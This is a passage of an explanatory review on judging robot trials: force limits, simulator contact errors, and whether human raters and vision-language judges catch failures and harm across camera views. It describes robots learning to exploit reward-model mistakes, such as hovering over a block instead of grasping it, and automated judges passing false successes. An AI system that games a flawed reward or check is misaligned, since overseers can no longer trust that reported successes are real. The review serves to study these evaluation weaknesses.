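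The 200 N limit comes from a technical specification for robots that work near people, and it doesn't suit every object. A 200 N force on a solid worktop may do no damage, but the light bulb in the earlier packing experiment counted as broken above 10 N. A single limit can therefore count harmless contacts and miss destructive ones.

OopsieVerse avoids this problem by giving objects their own limits, but Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that users have to set the values by hand and that the damage formulas are approximations. In the published settings, a beer bottle begins to lose health at a load of 15 and a wine bottle at 50, although both are glass.

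In navigation, the choice of collision test can change the result even more. Pham and colleagues found collisions in 41.7 percent of one policy's successes. Some other programs register a collision only when the robot hardly moves after a forward command, and this test found collisions in 6.4 percent of the same successes. The lower figure is misleading because, in the standard simulator, a robot that hits a wall can slide along it and keep moving.

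The researchers also ran the policies without sliding, so a collision stopped the robot. Success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 44 to 91 percent of the earlier successes with a collision became failures, compared with 11 to 42 percent of those without one. Many of the recorded collisions therefore mattered to the outcome, even though the benchmark doesn't measure force or damage. A robot that relies on sliding in simulation may get stuck in a real hallway.

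### Errors in simulated contact

Even a sensible force limit gives the wrong result if the simulated force is wrong. Simulators calculate contact in small time steps using simplified physics. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) found that some common simplifications can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

Recorded forces also depend on the simulator's numerical method. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a new robot simulator, tests a gripper holding an object still, when the upward force should equal the object's weight. In MuJoCo, the simulator that runs LIBERO and RoboCasa, the average error was more than 40,000 times larger with one method of advancing the simulation than with another. This was a single test by the developers of a rival simulator, and it didn't measure the error in SafeVLA-Bench, but it shows that a simulated robot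 can appear to hold an object steadily while the recorded forces are badly wrong.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts and that the size of a force peak partly reflects the simulator. They repeated their analysis, counting only forces that stayed above 200 N for at least two control steps (0.1 seconds). This removed 64 percent of the force violations on tabletops and 30 percent in kitchens. Across the kitchen policies, the share of successes that were unsafe fell from 38–56 percent to 26–46 percent. Brief spikes therefore explain part of the gap between success and safe success, but not most of it.

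Simulators can also create harm that the robot didn't cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* describes a robot that gently places a can in a basket. The simulator wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall and pushes the two apart in a single step, which launches the can at 22 metres per second. This usually turns a success into a failure, but sometimes the object lands back in its container. Of one policy's 216 successful trials on five such tasks, 19 contained this kind of error. A damage counter would probably count the violent contact against the robot.

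Those tasks aren't part of the four benchmarks, so the 19 cases don't give an error rate for those tasks. But the same audit found objects that started inside their supports in LIBERO and objects that stuck to an open gripper in RoboLab, the platform SafeStage runs on. Measurements on a physical robot would avoid such errors, so the three damaged boxes are valuable evidence despite the small number of trials.

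### Would a person have noticed?

None of the four benchmarks compares its harm records with ordinary raters' success labels or preferences, so none shows how often people overlook harm. The records do suggest which kinds of harm people would find hardest to see.

In SafeVLA-Bench, a force violation on a tabletop typically lasted one control step, or 50 milliseconds, which is one or two frames of ordinary video. A longer press may look the same whether it is light or hard. In the kitchen trials that counted as successes, force accounted for roughly half to 70 percent of each policy's violations, though some contacts count twice. Most of the rest involved tilting a carried object too far, which typically lasted almost three seconds, long enough for an attentive viewer to see. A rater can also tell that the robot pushed an object aside by comparing the first and last frames, because the object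 usually stays where it ends up.

The best evidence that people can see many of these harms comes from SafeStage. Luo and colleagues showed reviewers videos of 240 trials, told them the safety requirement for each task, and asked whether the robot had met it. The reviewers didn't know the result of the automatic check. The published percentages imply that the check marked 167 trials as unsafe and that the reviewers agreed on 160 of them, so they missed at most seven of the violations it found.

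In these trials, someone who knew what to look for could usually see the harm. For cases like the falling bottle, changing the question may therefore help more than adding a camera. This doesn't apply to every hidden contact, since the expert in the TouchSafeBench experiment also knew to look for collisions but often couldn't identify them from the robot's own cameras. Luo and colleagues also caution that brief contacts and small violations of a safe distance may be hard to see on video.

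Two tests on physical robots recorded successes that were visibly unsafe. Fan and colleagues had a small, low-cost arm put packages in a box, and one of the researchers labelled the videos. In 4 of 26 successful trials (15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 34 percent), the package slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still landed in the box. The arm had no calibrated force sensors, so the test could detect only visible harm.

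Balaji and colleagues transferred policies from their simulator to a physical arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. A policy trained on demonstrations from operators without damage information completed 14 of 20 trials, but only one of them safely. A policy trained on a larger set of demonstrations, after the researchers removed the harmful ones, completed 15 trials, 13 of them safely. The recorded harms included knocking over fragile objects and spilling water on the laptop. These would be hard for a person in the room to miss if asked about them.

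Another of their experiments shows why it is hard to separate the effect of what people are asked from the effect of what they can see. Some operators steered the simulated robot with only ordinary video, while others also saw a health bar for each object. The bars led to safer demonstrations. This could be because they revealed damage outside the picture, such as to a wine bottle that had fallen behind the furniture, or because they reminded operators that damage mattered.

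The experiment proposed earlier, in which two groups of raters watch the same trials from different cameras, could separate the effect of the camera view from that of the question if it varied both. Half of each group would judge only whether the robot had finished the task, and the other half would also report anything the robot hit, moved, dropped or spilled. If raters asked the extra question reported most of the harm even from the blocked camera, a laboratory could improve its labels by rewriting the form, but if they also needed the clearer view, it would have to install more cameras.

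## Automated judges that see through the same cameras

Many laboratories now use programs instead of people to judge robot trials. Some are reward models, which estimate how far a task has progressed. Others are general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Both kinds are relevant to human feedback because they often learn from human annotations and use the same camera images as a human rater. Robometer, the model whose scores led a robot to learn to open the wrong drawer, is one of these programs.

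Programs are also easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can show a program trials from one camera, then the same trials from three, and it will remember nothing from the first run. Comparisons this controlled are rare in human studies. The TouchSafeBench expert, for example, saw different clips in the two conditions and always saw the narrower views first.

### One camera or several on the same trials

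Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind HapCompass, ran one of the clearest tests of this kind in *Robo-Dopamine*. Their reward model is a VLM that receives pictures of a task's start and goal, plus earlier and later sets of pictures from the robot's cameras. It estimates how much the robot progressed towards the goal, or moved away from it, between the two sets. For the training data, people marked the key moments in successful demonstrations filmed by several synchronised cameras, and a program filled in the progress between those moments.

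The model expresses each change as a share of the distance left to cover, or of the distance already covered if the robot has gone backwards:

forwards: change = (new progress − old progress) / (1 − old progress)

backwards: change = (new progress − old progress) / old progress

A robot that goes from 60 to 80 percent has covered half of what was left, so the correct answer is +50 percent. If it slips from 60 to 30 percent, the correct answer is −50 percent. The program accumulates these changes over the trial and averages the result with two direct estimates, one measured from the start picture and one from the goal picture.

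The team recorded 60 real trials each of stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. For each task, a third of the trials succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. The program classified a trial as a success if its estimated progress ended above 80 percent and averaged more than 60 percent over its last third. It classified the remaining trials as partial successes if their progress averaged at least 40 percent overall, and as failures otherwise. The model classified 151 of the 180 trials correctly (83.9 percent) with one camera and 167 (92.8 percent) with several.

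The extra cameras cut the errors by more than half, from 29 to 13. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 15 points for the improvement. The published totals don't show how many of the corrected trials involved a blocked view, and another camera may also have helped by making depth clearer or showing a small detail up close.

A second test supports the result. The model estimated progress from shuffled video frames, and the researchers compared its estimates with the true order. Extra cameras improved the scores on all six sets of robot recordings. They made no difference on a set of first-person recordings of human hands, where there was presumably no second view to add.

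Tan and colleagues also tested two rival single-view reward models, which classified only 37 and 34 percent of the trials correctly. The researchers attribute these results mainly to objects disappearing behind the hand. But their own model reached 84 percent with one view, so a single view can't explain most of the gap. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. A rival that gave every successful trial a final score of 75 percent and every failed one 20 percent would separate them perfectly, yet none would count as a success under the rule. Comparing one model with and without the extra cameras provides much better evidence.

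Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, made a similar comparison with a VLM that detects failures. Given pictures from before and after a step, Guardian outputs its reasoning and a verdict on whether the robot completed the step. It also checks written plans before the robot moves, using one picture from the front. The table shows average accuracy over the team's test sets, alongside the Robo-Dopamine result.

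| Accuracy | One camera | Several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 83.9% | 92.8% |
| Guardian, each picture supplied separately | 72% | 83% |
| Guardian, pictures pasted into one image | 69% | 74% |
| Guardian checking plans (always one view) | 82% | 84% |

Accuracy on plans barely changed because those tests had no second view. The averages for completed steps also include some test sets filmed with one camera, so the benefit may be larger where several cameras were available. Pasting the pictures together halved the gain. The model then has to find the evidence in a smaller, more cluttered picture, so a second camera helps less if the program shrinks its images to fit.

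### From a wrong verdict to a reward

When Robo-Dopamine trains a physical robot, the program gives the reward for completing the task once estimated progress reaches 95 percent, and nobody has to confirm the success. An optional safeguard is meant to stop the robot from exploiting mistakes. It compares the estimate measured from the start picture with the one measured from the goal picture and reduces the weight of any moment at which they disagree:

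weight = exp(−20 × (difference / average)²)

The 20 is the value the team used in its simulated experiments. The weight is almost zero if the two estimates are 90 and 50 percent, and 0.99 if they are 90 and 88 percent. The weighting should catch many errors in unfamiliar situations, where the estimates tend to diverge. But both estimates use the same current images, so if a hand hovering in front of a block looks like a grasp, both can be high and the safeguard won't help.

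Guardian recognised 91 percent of successful steps but passed 24 percent of failed ones as successes. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 20 of every 100 attempts. At those rates, Guardian would approve about 18 of the successes and 19 of the failures, so more than half of the approved attempts would be false successes.

Guardian caught 96 percent of cases in which nothing had changed, but only 61 percent of cases in which the right object ended up in the wrong position or state. In one example, it correctly identified that a pot had moved to the right side of the stove but missed that the pot was above the burner instead of below it. A person read 300 of Guardian's explanations and found that, across three test sets, 68 to 93 percent of the wrong answers began with a mistaken description of the pictures.

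A judge that makes these errors can still be useful. Pacaud and colleagues had a physical robot retry steps that Guardian marked as failed. Over three tasks, success rose from 34 to 44 of 60 trials under normal conditions, and from 9 to 38 of 60 when a person moved or swapped objects during the trial. But a poor judge can be worse than none. With the same VLM without training on robot failures as the judge, success under normal conditions fell from 34 to 28 of 60.

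### Fourteen sources and a lean towards success

A judge that does well on its developers' tests may do worse elsewhere. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They report each model's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes it recognised and the share of failures it recognised. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.50.

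Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 0.77 across the sources. The company's open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.69. Guardian scored 0.63, about the same as the general model its developers started from. It did better than that model on the two sources from its own developers but worse on the other 11, where it scored 0.60 against 0.64. Guardian's gain from extra cameras may therefore not fully carry over to other robots and tasks.

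The hardest source contained 124 attempts at assembly steps such as aligning and twisting small parts. No model scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52, even though the models received video from two outside cameras and one on the wrist. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may lack knowledge of this assembly board or perform poorly on such small parts. The visible difference between a fully seated peg and a partly seated one may cover only a few dozen pixels.

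*FailBench* does not break down its results by camera view or occlusion, and the number of cameras per source is a poor substitute. Gemma scored 0.95 on a source with one camera and 0.58 on the assembly source with three, but the tasks differ so much that this comparison is almost no evidence of how much an extra camera helps.

One of its examples closely resembles the apparent grasp from 2017. A robot was supposed to pick up some toy grapes, but its gripper never closed. In the first camera's view, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other cameras showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views but failed to reconcile them, and labeled the attempt a success.

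The researchers read Gemma's reasoning and found that it often identified the uncertain point and then declared success anyway. In one trial, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The model wrote, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and approved the trial without answering. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that it could see the apple inside the bowl. More reasoning didn't seem to fix this, since explanations averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones.

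This evidence suggests a bias towards success, but it comes from an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors. Guardian's rates also suggest this bias, but two of the specialised detectors in *FailBench* labelled nearly every trial a failure, so not all automated judges share it. A laboratory should measure a judge's errors on successes and failures separately before using its labels, because overall accuracy can hide either bias.

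In a further experiment, Gemini first chose the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome, and the program cropped the fixed cameras' images to that area. Average balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly source, balanced accuracy rose from 0.567 to 0.591. Combining several models' answers helps little when they all do poorly on the same images, and a majority vote of the three strongest models did no better on this source, at 0.55.

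### Collisions seen from different cameras

The tests described so far are about whether the robot finished its task, while TouchSafeBench is about whether it hit something. Wang and colleagues tested the human expert described earlier and three VLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which has extra training for robotics.

The models were given the same two tasks as the expert, classifying the robot's current state and predicting collisions. The classification task used 150 clips each of safe operation, collisions with the room and collisions with the person, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The false-alarm rate is the share of near misses for which the model predicted a collision.

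| | Arm and head cameras | With two outside views | Overhead map only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct about the current state** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 58.2% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 52.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| **False alarms on near misses** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 74% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 70% | 28% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 34% | 34% | 6% |

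The best accuracy, 58.2 percent, is well above chance but far too low for a safety monitor. The outside views raised accuracy by about five points for two of the models and didn't help the third. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, so these effects are modest. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra views improved recognition of collisions with the person more than collisions with furniture and walls. Averaged over all the models and types of image, the models recognised only 21.5 percent of collisions with the room, less than guessing would achieve.

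The false-alarm rates are less precise, and Wang and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 20 points. The overhead map clearly reduced false alarms, probably because it shows both paths and leaves out the alarming close-up of a person. But it also made the models worse at recognising collisions already under way. A monitor may need the map to judge where the robot is heading and a close camera to tell whether it has touched something.

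These errors go in the opposite direction from the bias towards success in *FailBench*. The models often raised an alarm because a person was near, but missed the robot hitting a wall. In some clips, a wall filled the arm camera's view, and the model dismissed it because most of the robot's body was behind the camera. In others, the model reported a collision only if the robot visibly penetrated or deformed the object, though light contact does neither.

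To check whether simulated images were to blame, the team tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people, filmed by a camera on a person's head. The robot never touched anyone, so the task was to judge whether it was within one metre. The model was right on 26 of 50 clips, about chance, and raised a false alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. It estimated distance poorly, placing the robot within one metre in six of 20 frames where it was more than two metres away. It did better at predicting an approach, getting 33 of 50 right, perhaps because those frames were further apart in time and showed the movement more clearly.

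### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

Better models should fix some of the errors above without any change to the cameras, and AI companies have released stronger ones since these tests. The images contained evidence that the tested models failed to use. The grapes were visible on the table in two pictures. In TouchSafeBench, the human expert classified the current state correctly in 61 percent of clips with the arm and head cameras and 75 percent with the outside views, ahead of every model.

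With the narrower views, the expert was no better than GPT-5.5 at recognising collisions with the room. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from what the cameras did not show.

A stronger judge can make better use of faint cues, such as a shadow under the block or a slight movement when the fingers close. It can't tell apart two events that produce identical recordings. Suppose 100 trials end with exactly the same picture of a hand over a block, and the robot is holding the block in 70 of them. If a fraction q of the trials are real grasps, the best possible accuracy is:

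best accuracy = max(q, 1 − q)

Here that is 70 percent, which the judge reaches by calling every trial a success and accepting 30 false ones.

Training then changes q. In the earlier calculation, the trained robot hovered about 100 times as often as it grasped, so q would fall to about 1 percent. A judge that learned this but couldn't tell hovering from grasping could be right 99 percent of the time by calling every such trial a failure. But it would also reject every real grasp, making it useless for training because the robot would get no reward for grasping.

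The limit depends on all the judge's inputs, not only its cameras. A gripper usually closes further when it is empty than when it is holding a block, so its finger position may show whether it has the block when the image doesn't. Four of the sources in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, but the models received only images and text. Giving a judge those recordings might help more with assembly than replacing it with a larger model that receives the same video.

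A good judge should also recognise when it can't tell. In the real recordings, GPT-5.5 often left the distance blank because it couldn't locate a distant robot, but it predicted a near-collision in 8 of the 13 clips where the robot stayed far away. Neither that test nor *FailBench* offered "cannot tell" as a final answer. That option would let a laboratory leave unclear trials unlabelled, or request another view as in the gearbox experiment. The laboratory would still have to check that the judge used it, since the evaluators in 2017 could also decline to compare two clips.

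### From automated judges to human ones

The camera comparisons suggest that extra views would also help human raters. If a second camera lets a program tell a real success from an apparent one, its images probably contain evidence that a person could use too. The size of the benefit to people is hard to predict from the programs' results.

Human raters may get more information than automated judges from a single camera. Guardian's input covers only the moments before and after a step, and TouchSafeBench supplies three moments, while a human rater usually watches the whole video. A rater who sees the block stay still as the hand rises doesn't need a side view to know the grasp failed. People may also make better use of a second camera. The expert's accuracy rose by 14 points with the outside views, compared with 5 for GPT-5.5, although practice may explain part of the expert's gain. However,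 an automated judge can check three videos for every trial without fatigue.

Assuming that people share the models' bias towards judging attempts successful would be even riskier. The human evaluators in 2017 mistook a hovering hand for a grasp, as Gemma did with the grapes, but they had only one view and Gemma had three. A person who saw the grapes lying on the table from two sides would probably have noticed that the robot wasn't holding them.

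The tests on physical robots also share a weakness with human feedback. Many of the labels in *FailBench* come from the operators or evaluators who ran the trials, and record whether the robot completed its task. If an operator overlooked a glass that cracked behind the gripper, a judge that also overlooked it would be scored as correct.
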